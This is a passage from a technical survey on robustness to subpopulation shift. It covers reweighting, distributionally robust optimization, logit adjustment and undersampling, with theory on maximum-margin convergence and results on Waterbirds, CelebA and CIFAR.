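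| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

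Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels produces about 480 wrong labels, twice the number of birds on an unusual background. Group labels don't necessarily help, since a group is defined partly by the label. If the groups come from the flipped labels, the "waterbird on land" group gains about 350 landbirds on land and keeps about 50 of its original 56 images. Group DRO then puts extra weight on a group that is 87% mislabeled.

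Part of POTER's advantage comes from its reference set, which it builds from validation images with correct labels and known groups, whereas the other methods rely on noisy losses. Jo and colleagues did not test CVaR or focal loss in this comparison, so the drop in accuracy is only indirect evidence about those two.

Outlier-robust variants are designed to limit the damage from bad data while keeping the worst-case objective. DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) first discards a fraction ε of the examples with the highest losses, then applies CVaR or χ² to the rest. With ε = 0.2, it removes the loss of 3.0 from the five-loss example, and CVaR at α = 0.4 falls from 2.0 to 0.78. This is an improvement if the removed example was mislabeled, but if it was a correctly labeled waterbird on land, DORO has discarded the kind of example the worst-case objective was meant to protect.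 On Waterbirds, an ε of 1.2% is enough to discard all 56 waterbirds on land.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study a gentler alternative that divides the data into blocks, caps extreme values in each block and takes the median of the block estimates. They prove that the resulting CVaR estimate stays close to the true value if fewer than half of the examples are corrupted and the sample is large enough. However, the error bound is proportional to 1/α, and the procedure isn't practical for models with many parameters. They also show that when losses have heavy tails, changing one observation can reverse which of two models has the lower CVaR, even if one is clearly better in the population. The probability of this shrinks only slowly as the dataset grows.

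None of these corrections can determine from the loss alone why an example's loss is high. A mislabeled landbird and a correctly labeled waterbird on land can have the same loss, and telling them apart takes other information, such as a small set of examples with verified labels and groups.

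## Theory: what weights change in a model that fits its training data

Weights have their clearest effect on a model that can't fit all its training examples, because the weights determine which examples it gets wrong. Suppose a model can't tell 100 examples apart, and 90 of them have label A and 10 have label B. It must give all 100 the same prediction, so it will be wrong on one of the labels. Under ERM, it gives label A a probability of 0.9. If each B example has a weight of 20 and each A example a weight of 1, the B examples have a total weight of 200 against 90, and the model predicts B.

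An overparameterized model can tell the 100 examples apart and predict every label correctly, so the weights have no errors to shift from some examples to others. Wen, Yu and Greiner showed in 2014 that a model that brings an unweighted convex loss to zero also minimizes every reweighted version of that loss (cited in Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*). Weights could still change which of the many well-fitting models gradient descent finds.

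### The maximum-margin boundary

A linear classifier with labels +1 and −1 gives each example x the score θ·x. The margin of example i is z_i = y_i (θ·x_i), which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, is log(1 + e^(−z)), or about e^(−z) when z is large. If the data are linearly separable, some θ makes every margin positive, and scaling up that θ always lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore never reaches a minimum. The length of θ grows without limit, but the predicted labels depend only on its direction.

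Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which is the θ of length 1 whose smallest margin is largest. The examples with this smallest margin, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Positive weights don't change the boundary, and Wang and colleagues give a short argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times in the training set, and extra copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

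The algebra also shows how the effect fades. For large margins, a weighted loss is

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w))

so a weight of w is worth a fixed shift of log w in the margin. On Waterbirds, the group weight of a waterbird on land is 62 times that of a landbird on land, which is worth a shift of about 4.1. That is a lot when typical margins are 5 and very little when they are 500.

An example with two training points makes this concrete. Put an example with a common label at position 0 on a line and one with a rare label at position 1, and let the score for the rare label be a(x − c). The boundary lies at c, and a is the slope of the score. The margins are ac and a(1 − c). If the rare example has weight w, the loss for large a is about e^(−ac) + w e^(−a(1−c)), and for a fixed slope the best boundary is

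c = 1/2 − (log w)/(2a)

With a weight of w = 100, the boundary is at 0.38 when the slope a is 20 and at 0.49 when a is 200. The weight pushes the boundary toward the common example, but the boundary moves back toward the midpoint as the slope grows.

### What weights still do in finite training

Byrd and Lipton had observed in experiments that weights lose their influence as training continues. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, set out to explain this. For linear models on separable data, they prove that after t steps the distance between the direction of θ and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

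[log n + KL(p* ‖ w) + M] / (γ* log t)

Here γ* is the largest achievable margin, and M limits how far the raw weights can be from 1. The vector p* gives each example's contribution to the maximum-margin solution, so it is zero except on support vectors. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p* and the weights normalized to sum to 1.

The limit and the 1/log t rate are the same for all positive weights, but the constant is smaller when the weights resemble p*. Extra weight on examples near the boundary can therefore speed up training, which gives some support to weighting hard examples. At this rate, going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound, so a real training run may stop while the weights still have a visible effect.

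If the data are only partly separable, the weights affect the model however long it trains. Xu and colleagues split such data into a largest separable part and a remainder. In the directions spanned by the remainder, θ converges to a finite point that depends on the weights, much as in a small model. In the other directions, the limit is again a maximum-margin solution that does not depend on the weights.

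For neural networks, the analysis adds a penalty on the size of the parameters and lets its strength shrink to zero. The network's smallest margin, measured with the parameters rescaled to a standard length, then approaches its largest possible value regardless of how the training examples are weighted. The result requires that the network can separate the data and that multiplying its parameters by a constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms satisfy the second condition. The theorem describes the best solution of the penalized problem and does not prove that gradient descent finds it.

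Xu and colleagues also bound the error of a network with H layers on the target distribution. For any margin threshold m, the error is at most the sum of two main terms and a small remainder:

(1/n) Σ_i [p_test(x_i) / p_train(x_i)] · 1[margin of i < m] + C √(χ² + 1) / (m H^((H−1)/2) √n)

The margins are those of the rescaled network, C is the largest input norm, and χ² measures how far the target distribution is from the training distribution. The training weights affect the bound only through the margins, so the bound improves if training gives larger margins to examples that are more common in the target distribution. If the target is a version of Waterbirds with four equally common groups, χ² + 1 is about 7.4, which increases the second term as much as cutting the training set to its effective sample size of about 650.

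### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights leave out Group DRO and other methods that adjust weights as they go. Zhai and colleagues cover these with what they call generalized reweighting, in which each training step can use a new set of example weights. Their simplest result concerns a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. One gradient step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σ_i q_i(t) (θ(t)·x_i − y_i) x_i

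where q_i(t) is the current weight of example i and η is the learning rate. Every step adds some multiple of each training input to θ. The weights change the multiples, but θ can never leave the space that the training inputs span around its starting point. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the training labels. Any weighting scheme that drives the training error to zero must end there.

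Suppose a linear model is trained on the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with target values 1 and −1. Infinitely many parameter vectors fit this data, since θ = (1 + s, −1 + s, −s) works for any number s. Training that starts from zero can only reach vectors of the form (a, b, a + b), and the only one that fits is (1, −1, 0). Weighting one example a thousand times more than the other changes the path and speed of training, but training still ends at (1, −1, 0).

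To check the result, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model converged to the same parameters under ERM, inverse-frequency weighting and Group DRO.

The argument extends to very wide networks because their parameters move little during training. Near its starting point, such a network is approximately linear in its parameters:

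f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + (θ − θ_0)·∇f(x; θ_0)

The gradients ∇f(x_i; θ_0) take the place of the inputs x_i, and the span argument applies to them. The hard part is proving that the approximation stays accurate throughout training as the network's weights change. Zhai and colleagues found errors in an earlier proof for unweighted training and repaired it by starting the last layer's connection weights at zero. For squared loss, they conclude that if a reweighted network and an ERM network start from the same point, their predictions differ in the long run by at most a constant times d^(−1/4), where d is the width of the layers. Making the network 16 times wider halves this bound.

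A penalty on the distance ‖θ − θ_0‖² gives the weighted loss a minimum that depends on the weights, but the effect is small if the model still fits its training data. If the regularized network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most a constant times √ε, apart from the width term. In the six-digit experiment, the three methods still converged to the same parameters under a weak penalty, but under one 100 times stronger they ended at different parameters and the training loss no longer reached zero. The theory explains why the original Group DRO experiments needed strong regularization and lost training accuracy as a result.

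For logistic loss, the parameters θ of a linear model again converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier if the example weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small enough. No matching theorem exists for unregularized wide networks, because their parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation stops holding. With regularization, Zhai and colleagues prove that a wide network classifies an input the same way as its maximum-margin linear approximation if the approximation's margin on that input is large enough. As the training loss ε falls, the required margin shrinks only as 1/√(−log 2ε), so lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 cuts the required margin by less than half.

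### Where the theorems stop

The results cover linear models and very wide, fully connected networks after long training. The wide-network proofs also require a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The results imply that reweighting produces nearly the same model as ERM, whether or not ERM does well on rare groups, and that this model depends on the training examples and the initial parameters. A better pretrained network or more data can therefore help even when reweighting does not. The theorems do not apply to undersampling, because it changes the set of training examples.

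CVaR gives zero weight to every example whose loss is below its threshold, so it doesn't meet the logistic theorems' requirement that weights stay above zero. For squared loss, the span argument allows zero weights as long as the training error still goes to zero. Only the accompanying proof that the error goes to zero needs positive weights.

A short derivation, which is not in the paper by Zhai and colleagues, suggests that minimizing CVaR also leads to the maximum-margin classifier. With n examples and αn at least 1, CVaR lies between the largest loss divided by αn and the largest loss. When the loss is close to e^(−z), dividing it by αn only adds the constant log(αn) to the margin z. Among linear classifiers whose weight vectors have a given length, the one with the lowest CVaR therefore approaches the maximum-margin classifier as that length grows. The derivation doesn't show whether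 gradient descent reaches these minimizers.

Focal loss needs its own derivation as well. At a large margin z, the probability of a wrong prediction, 1 − p, is close to e^(−z), and so is −log p. Multiplying gives

FL = (1 − p)^γ · (−log p) ≈ e^(−γz) · e^(−z) = e^(−(γ+1)z)

With γ = 2, focal loss falls as e^(−3z), which is steeper than cross-entropy but still exponential. A class weight of w is then equivalent to shifting the margin by (log w)/3, which also becomes negligible as margins grow. The tail of focal loss therefore gives no reason to expect it to end at a different boundary from cross-entropy.

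That argument is also not a theorem, because the convergence result of Zhai and colleagues assumes a convex loss and focal loss is not convex. The slope of a convex loss can only become less steep as the margin z increases. The slope of focal loss is −(1 − p) g(p), where g is the gradient ratio from the previous section. With γ = 2, it goes from −1 at very negative margins to about −1.13 near z = −2.8 before flattening out. The theorem still doesn't apply if focal loss is described as cross-entropy with changing weights, because the relative weights of examples beyond the smallest margin shrink to zero. However, the loss is non-convex only for badly misclassified examples. A model that gets every training example right is outside that range, which makes the maximum-margin limit plausible.

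### Losses with a polynomial tail

Wang and colleagues trace the failure of weighting to the exponential tail of the loss and replace it with a slower one. For margins of at least β, their loss is

ℓ(z) = 1 / (z − β + 1)^r

with r > 0, and for smaller margins it can follow a scaled logistic loss or another suitable convex curve. Once margins are large, doubling all of them divides every loss by about the same factor, 2^r. The relative importance of the examples stays the same, so the weights keep their influence. On linearly separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction that minimizes

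Σ_i w_i / z_i^r

over all θ of length 1 with positive margins, and this direction depends on the weights. In the two-point example with r = 1 and a weight of 100, the rare example's margin is √100 = 10 times that of the common example. The boundary stays at 0.09 however steep the score becomes.

To find out whether this lowers test error, Wang and colleagues analyze two clusters of points in very high dimension, one for each label. The common label has τ times as many training examples as the rare one, and the test set is balanced. They prove that with r = 1 and a weight of about τ³ on rare examples, the test error is at most

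exp(−c n ‖μ‖⁴ / (τ d))

where ‖μ‖ is the distance of each cluster's center from the origin, d is the dimension and c is a constant. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough. In one scaling of n, τ and ‖μ‖ with d, the first error goes to zero as d grows while the second stays above 1/8.

A rough calculation explains why the weight is τ³ rather than the τ given by the importance-weighting identity. The training inputs here are nearly orthogonal and have similar lengths. The classifier is a weighted sum of them, and each example's margin is proportional to its coefficient in the sum. The maximum-margin classifier gives all examples nearly equal coefficients, so the common cluster contributes τ times as much as the rare one. Minimizing Σ w_i / z_i for a fixed length of θ makes each margin proportional to w_i^(1/3), so the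 rare cluster contributes as much as the common one only when w^(1/3) = τ. In the two-point example, the margin grew as the square root of the weight, so the best power depends on the geometry of the data as well as on the loss.

Real networks do not satisfy these assumptions, so the paper also includes experiments. The networks were trained without regularization past 100% training accuracy on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and on a 2% sample of CelebA whose smallest group has 33 images. With importance weights, the polynomial loss gave significantly higher test accuracy than cross-entropy on both datasets, by as much as 9%. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 further improved accuracy with the polynomial loss but had little effect with cross-entropy.

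The polynomial loss's advantage over other specialized losses is less clear. On cats and dogs, the vector-scaling loss described below reached only 58.6% when Wang and colleagues searched the hyperparameter ranges from its original paper. A wider search raised its score by 10 points, to 2 points above the polynomial loss.

### Additive and multiplicative logit adjustments

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021) corrects for rare labels by shifting a network's logits, which are its outputs before they become probabilities, according to label frequency. The shift can be applied to a trained model or in the loss during training. For a trained model, the correction follows from Bayes' theorem, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) sets out. If label y has a training share of π_y, then P_train(y | x) is proportional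 to P(x | y) π_y. Subtracting log π_y from each label's logit removes the factor π_y and gives the probabilities for a population in which all labels are equally common. For example, if a model gives a probability of 10% to a label that makes up 1% of a two-label training set, the adjusted probability is 92%.

The derivation assumes that the model's probabilities match those of the training distribution, which is not true of a network that has become overconfident by fitting every example. Like label weighting, it also assumes that the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same between training and test, which is not true on Waterbirds. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this second assumption for rare labels with few training images.

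During training, the adjustment adds log π_y to each logit inside the cross-entropy, so a rare label needs a higher logit to reach the same loss. The label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) also uses an additive term. Its required margin is proportional to the inverse fourth root of the label's frequency, according to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023). A label that is 100 times rarer gets a margin about 3.2 times as large.

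Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine weights with both additive and multiplicative adjustments in the vector-scaling (VS) loss. For two labels it is

ℓ(z) = ω_y log(1 + e^(ι_y) e^(−Δ_y z))

where ω_y is an ordinary weight, ι_y an additive adjustment and Δ_y a multiplicative one. For large margins the loss is about ω_y e^(ι_y) e^(−Δ_y z). The additive term therefore behaves like another weight, and its effect fades in the same way. The multiplicative factor scales the margin itself, so its effect lasts.

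For linear models on separable data, Kini and colleagues prove that the minimizers of the loss approach the solution of a cost-sensitive support vector machine as the bound on the length of θ increases. In this solution, the smallest margin for the rare label is δ = Δ_common / Δ_rare times the smallest margin for the common label. A smaller Δ_rare therefore moves the boundary toward the common label's examples. The weights and additive terms don't affect which solution the minimizers approach.

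The table gives the boundary's position in the two-point example, calculated from the loss formulas. Smaller numbers mean that a larger region is classified as the rare label.

| Loss | Slope a = 20 | Slope a = 200 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logistic, weight of 100 on the rare label | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Logistic, additive adjustment of log 100 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
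| Focal, γ = 2, weight of 100 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logistic, multiplicative factor of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Polynomial, r = 1, weight of 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Multiplicative factors can reduce the rare label's influence early in training. When all scores are still zero, the gradient of an example is proportional to ω_y Δ_y, so a Δ_y of 0.5 for the rare label halves its influence. A larger additive term for the rare label can offset this, so Kini and colleagues use both.

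Their results on CIFAR images only partly fit the theory. They removed images from some classes until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. Class sizes either declined gradually across the classes or dropped in a single step, with half the classes made smaller. The table shows accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10 images.

| Loss | Gradual decline | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.9% | 62.7% |
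| Weighted cross-entropy | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| LDAM | 73.4% | 66.6% |
| Additive adjustment | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Multiplicative adjustment | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| VS loss | 80.8% | 79.1% |

The additive adjustment alone beat the multiplicative one in both columns and on CIFAR-100, although in the limit it should do no better than plain cross-entropy. Training probably stopped well short of that limit. Kini and colleagues also chose hyperparameters on the same images they used for the final scores, which favors the losses with more settings to tune.

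Their Waterbirds results are closer to the prediction. They set the adjustments by group and trained for 300 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with cross-entropy, 70.1% with additive adjustments, 75.4% with multiplicative ones and 76.7% with both. Group DRO reached 75.2% with cross-entropy and 79.9% with the multiplicative adjustments. Every method except cross-entropy alone used group labels, so the differences among those methods come from the form of the loss.

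### Networks that learn features

The wide-network theorems describe networks whose internal features barely change during training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies the opposite extreme, where the features of each training example are free parameters. The logits are the product WH, where W holds the last layer's weights and H holds the features, and training adjusts both. Half the classes are common and half are rare, with R times as many examples in each common class as in each rare one.

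Under squared loss, ordinary and weighted training end at the same logits, which fit the labels exactly, but the order of learning differs. Ordinary training first separates the common classes from one another, then common from rare, and finally the rare classes from one another. The time each distinction takes is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix, and the values for common classes are √R times those for rare ones. The delay between the first and last distinctions, relative to the time of the first, is therefore √R − 1. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency keep this delay to at most √2 − 1. For R = 100, they cut it from 9 to about 0.3.

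The square root matters because full inverse-frequency weights, put into the same equations, make the rare classes √R times faster to separate than the common ones, which reverses the original order. This may be one reason exponents below 1 often work well in practice, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis note.

They saw a similar order in a small convolutional network trained on four digit classes, two with 100 images and two with 10. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it learned all four by about step 70. The theory explains why stopping early can preserve a benefit of weighting that longer training removes. But it covers only the fit to training data, assumes specially aligned initial parameters, and does not include a spurious attribute.

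*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a two-layer ReLU network trained with logistic loss on fresh examples at every step, where the spurious feature is linear and the true signal is quadratic. The paper proves that an easier spurious feature delays learning of the signal. In its simulations, the network keeps the spurious feature even after learning the signal, and separate sets of neurons represent the two. The theory also predicts that balancing groups by discarding data slows the initial learning of the spurious feature, but the paper proves no corresponding result for reweighting.

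## Theory: when discarding data helps

Undersampling discards most of the training data. In CelebA, for example, it discards about 97% of the photographs. It still often scores about as well as methods that keep all the data, although learning theory normally predicts that a classifier trained on fewer examples will do worse. The explanation is partly geometric and partly that the discarded examples may contain little information about the rare group.

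### How deleting examples moves a maximum-margin boundary

On separable data, positive weights don't change the maximum-margin boundary, but deleting an example can, because that amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

Suppose three common examples sit at 0, 0.2 and 0.6 on a line, and a rare example sits at 1. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0.8, halfway between the closest examples with different labels. Giving the example at 0.6 a weight of 0.001 slows the approach to this boundary but doesn't move it. Deleting that example moves the boundary to 0.6. Deleting the examples at 0 and 0.2 instead leaves it at 0.8.

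Undersampling deletes examples at random, but in a large group it will probably delete the ones that determine the boundary. On Waterbirds, it keeps 56 of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so each has a 98.4% chance of being deleted. With one feature, deleting common examples can only move the boundary away from the rare ones, but with several features it can also change the boundary's direction.

### A lower bound set by the rare group

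Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask how much any method could gain from the extra majority-group examples. In their setting, each input is a number between 0 and 1 and there are two labels. The training set has n_maj examples from a majority group and n_min from a minority group, and each example's group is known. Half the test examples come from each group. Excess risk is the test error minus the error of the best possible classifier. Minimax excess risk is the excess risk of the best method on the distributions that are hardest for it.

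They first take the two labels as the groups and assume that the density of inputs within each label changes gradually. For any method, the minimax excess risk is then at least

(1/600) · n_min^(−1/3)

The result doesn't depend on the number of common examples. With unlimited common examples, a method would learn the common label's density at every point, but it would still need rare examples to determine whether the rare label's density is higher or lower there.

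After undersampling, a simple method reaches the same rate. It cuts the interval into bins and predicts the more frequent label in each. A rough calculation explains the exponent. If the bins have width h, treating the densities as constant within a bin causes an error of order h. Each bin holds about n_min · h rare examples, so chance variation adds an error of order 1/√(n_min · h). Wider bins increase the first error and reduce the second, and the two are equal at h = n_min^(−1/3), which makes the total error of order n_min^(−1/3) as well. At this rate, halving the error takes eight times as many rare examples, and reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many.

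This makes undersampling optimal up to a constant factor, but doesn't show that it beats the alternatives. The binning method compares two estimated densities, which are equally noisy after undersampling. Keeping an unlimited number of common examples would remove the noise from one of them. That would halve the variance, as doubling the balanced sample would, and at this convergence rate lower the error by about 21%. The theorem therefore explains why undersampling does little harm, but not why it sometimes improves results.

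### Overlap between the groups

Common examples become more useful if the groups differ only in which inputs they contain, and the relation between input and label is the same in both. Chatterji and colleagues measure the overlap τ as 1 minus the total variation distance between the two input distributions, so τ is 0 if the groups share no inputs and 1 if they are identical. The lower bound becomes

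1 / (200 · [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3))

The table works this out for 100 rare and 10,000 common examples.

| Overlap τ | n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ | Lower bound, relative to no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 1,190 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 5,150 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 10,100 | 0.27 |

The guarantee for undersampling is of order n_min^(−1/3) regardless of the overlap, because the method never uses the extra examples. Undersampling is optimal up to a constant factor only if the overlap is small compared with n_min/n_maj, which is 1% here. At greater overlap, a method that keeps the data could do several times better.

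Neither bound predicts the error on a particular dataset. With 56 rare examples, the first one guarantees an excess error of only 0.04 percentage points, so it is useful for showing how the error scales with the number of rare examples. The bounds also describe the worst case, in which the answer at one point is almost no help in predicting the answer a short distance away. With d features instead of one, the binning calculation gives an exponent of −1/(d + 2), so at d = 10 halving the error would take 4,096 times as many rare examples. Image classifiers could hardly learn if photographs were that unstructured. Real data usually have more structure. Photographs of waterbirds on land and on water hardly overlap as sets of pixels, but a network can still learn the shape of a duck from one set and recognize it in the other. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that a method has to use some structure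 in the shift to beat undersampling, and they list MultiNLI as one dataset where undersampling falls well short of the best method.

They also tested whether the number of rare examples limits the accuracy of real networks. They started with 2,500 images of cats and 500 of dogs, trained convolutional networks with importance weights and early stopping, and measured accuracy on balanced test images. Adding only dog images raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding only cat images gave little or no gain and sometimes lowered it. The number of rare examples seems to matter more than the class ratio, because adding both animals in the original ratio of five to one gave a similar improvement, less than 2 points above adding dogs alone.

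### Extreme examples in a large class

A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses this to explain how undersampling can do better than ERM for maximum-margin linear classifiers.

Suppose the inputs of a common class follow a normal distribution centered at −4 and those of a rare class follow one centered at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary that minimizes the worse of the two error rates is at 0. Among 10,000 common examples, the highest is on average 3.85 above the class center, at −0.15. Among 100 rare examples, the lowest is on average 2.51 below the class center, at 1.49. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between these two examples, at about 0.67. It is closer to the rare class because larger samples tend to contain more extreme values. At 0.67, the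 classifier misses 0.043% of rare examples, about 14 times as many as at 0.

After undersampling, each class has 100 examples and the extremes are equally far from their centers on average, so the boundary is centered on 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.30 across samples. Undersampling helps here because it removes a shift larger than the remaining variation. Whether it helps depends on the tails of the distribution, so the table repeats the calculation for three distributions, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

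| Distribution within each class | Shift toward the rare class with all the data | Standard deviation of the boundary after undersampling |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Normal | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Exponential tail facing the other class | 2.3 | 0.90 |

A uniform distribution has a hard edge. The most extreme of 100 examples is already close to that edge, and none of 10,000 can go past it, so the extra examples in the large class make almost no difference. In this example, the boundary is on average about equally far from the ideal with and without undersampling. The general theorem for bounded distributions is weaker. For uniform data, it shows only that, with a probability of at least roughly 1/16, ERM does at least as well as undersampling.

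Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the benefit of undersampling to "heavy tails", but their theorems cover bounded distributions and the normal and exponential distributions, which extreme-value theory classes as light-tailed. They leave out heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto. In samples from these, the largest value grows as a power of the sample size, so imbalance should shift the boundary further. But the largest value also fluctuates by about as much as its size, so a balanced sample wouldn't reliably put the boundary in the middle.

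In the one-dimensional example, undersampling only corrects the position of the boundary, and moving the decision threshold would do the same without discarding anything. Undersampling can do more than a threshold change when the groups are defined by an attribute as well as a label. Chaudhuri and colleagues place four groups in a plane, with one coordinate following the label and the other following a spurious attribute. If the large groups extend far enough past the small ones, the small ones no longer touch the margin. ERM then converges to the boundary it would have learned without them. That boundary is tilted toward the spurious attribute, and moving the threshold can't correct the tilt. Undersampling makes all four groups extend about equally far, and they prove that this lowers the worst-group error.

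The proof requires a fairly weak spurious attribute. The extremes of the large groups must extend past those of the small groups by at least the distance between the two attribute values. In the paper's Gaussian example, with p examples in each large group and √p in each small one, this holds only when the spurious feature's weight in the final classifier is below 12% of the core feature's. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so stronger spurious features may also tilt the boundary, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

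On Waterbirds and CelebA, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that retraining the last layer of real networks on balanced data improved worst-group accuracy, both with all 2,048 features and with only the four main directions of variation. Histograms of the main features had visible tails. These results suggest that extreme examples caused the original failure but don't establish it, since few real features have a sharp edge like a uniform distribution and most would show tails anyway.

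### Weights as a trade between bias and variance

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* that when a model can't fit every training example, the weights given by the importance-weighting identity are usually too extreme for a finite sample. These weights remove the bias toward common groups, but they make the fitted model depend heavily on a few rare examples.

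Their analysis uses linear regression with d features and two groups. The groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts, a_0 and a_1, and the model has only one intercept. Group 1 makes up a share p_tr of the n training examples and p_te of the test examples, and it receives a share p of the total weight. For large n, the expected squared test error is approximately

[p_te(1 − p)² + (1 − p_te)p²](a_1 − a_0)² + σ²[p²/p_tr + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_tr)](d + 1)/n + σ²

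where σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term is the bias, which is smallest at p = p_te, the value from the identity. The second is the variance, which is smallest at p = p_tr, where every example has the same weight. The best value lies in between:

p* = (p_te + η p_tr)/(1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1) / [n(a_1 − a_0)² p_tr(1 − p_tr)]

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 5% of them from the rare group, and 50 features. The intercepts differ by 1, σ² = 1, and the test set is split equally between the groups. Then η is about 1.07 and p* is 27%. The table omits the constant σ².

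| Method | Weight on the rare group | Bias term | Variance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Best weights | 27% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Equal group weights | 50% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Undersampling to 50 examples per group | 50% | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Equal group weights do slightly worse here than no weights. They weight each rare example 19 times as heavily as a common one, while the best ratio is about 7. Undersampling removes the same bias as equal weights but nearly doubles the variance. The formula probably understates undersampling's error, because it is a large-sample approximation and only 100 examples remain to fit 51 parameters. With 10,000 training examples, p* rises to 46% and equal weights are almost as good as the best ones, at 0.277 against 0.275. Undersampling is only slightly worse, at 0.30.

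Outside this simple model there is no formula for the best weights, so Holstege and colleagues estimate them. They hold out part of the training data, train on the rest, and adjust the group weights to reduce the held-out loss, which is still weighted according to the identity. They applied the procedure to five methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, retraining only the last layer of each network with a penalty on its parameters. The metric they optimized improved significantly at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset. The largest gain was 5.61 percentage points, but only five gains exceeded one point. Each comparison used five runs and a one-sided test, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

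The benefit of optimized weights varied with sample size roughly as predicted. On smaller subsets of CelebA, it peaked at about 10% of the data and fell at 5%, probably because the held-out part had become too small to choose weights reliably. For undersampling, the procedure tunes the fraction of each group to keep, so exact balance is one of many options.

### When to discard, weight or do neither

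The three arguments make different assumptions about the model, so their recommendations apply in different situations.

| Argument | Discard | Weight | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound (Chatterji and colleagues) | The groups hardly overlap and nothing else is known about the shift, so discarding costs at most a constant factor | No specific case for weights, but at high overlap a method should keep the common examples | The groups have identical distributions |
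| Extreme values (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | The model separates its training data and larger samples reach further out | No case for weights once training has converged | The distributions have hard edges |
| Bias and variance (Holstege and colleagues) | No statistical advantage over weighting | The model can't fit everything, the groups differ clearly and the sample is large enough | The groups hardly differ, or noise dominates |

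Saving computation is another reason to discard data. *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models* (Chen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2024) derives an undersampling rate that balances statistical accuracy against computation. For rare labels, *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) recommends undersampling when computation is the constraint and randomly repeating rare examples when data are scarce, because repetition uses the sample more efficiently. Its guarantees for the two methods match up to logarithmic factors. The analysis assumes that the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same and that the model class contains the correct answer, so it doesn't cover a spurious attribute.

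Xia and Klusowski also show why a rare label may need neither remedy. Suppose the examples of each label follow a normal distribution, the two centers are two standard deviations apart, and one label is 99 times as common as the other. Even with unlimited data, the best possible classifier for these proportions misses 90% of the rare examples, compared with 16% for the best classifier for equal proportions. To target equal proportions, one can train on the original data and correct the predicted probabilities for the label frequencies, as in logit adjustment. However, in simple parametric models, the error bound for this correction is larger than the bound for rebalancing by a factor of one over the square root of the rare label's share, which is 10 for a label with a 1% share. Since both are upper bounds, the actual gap could be smaller.

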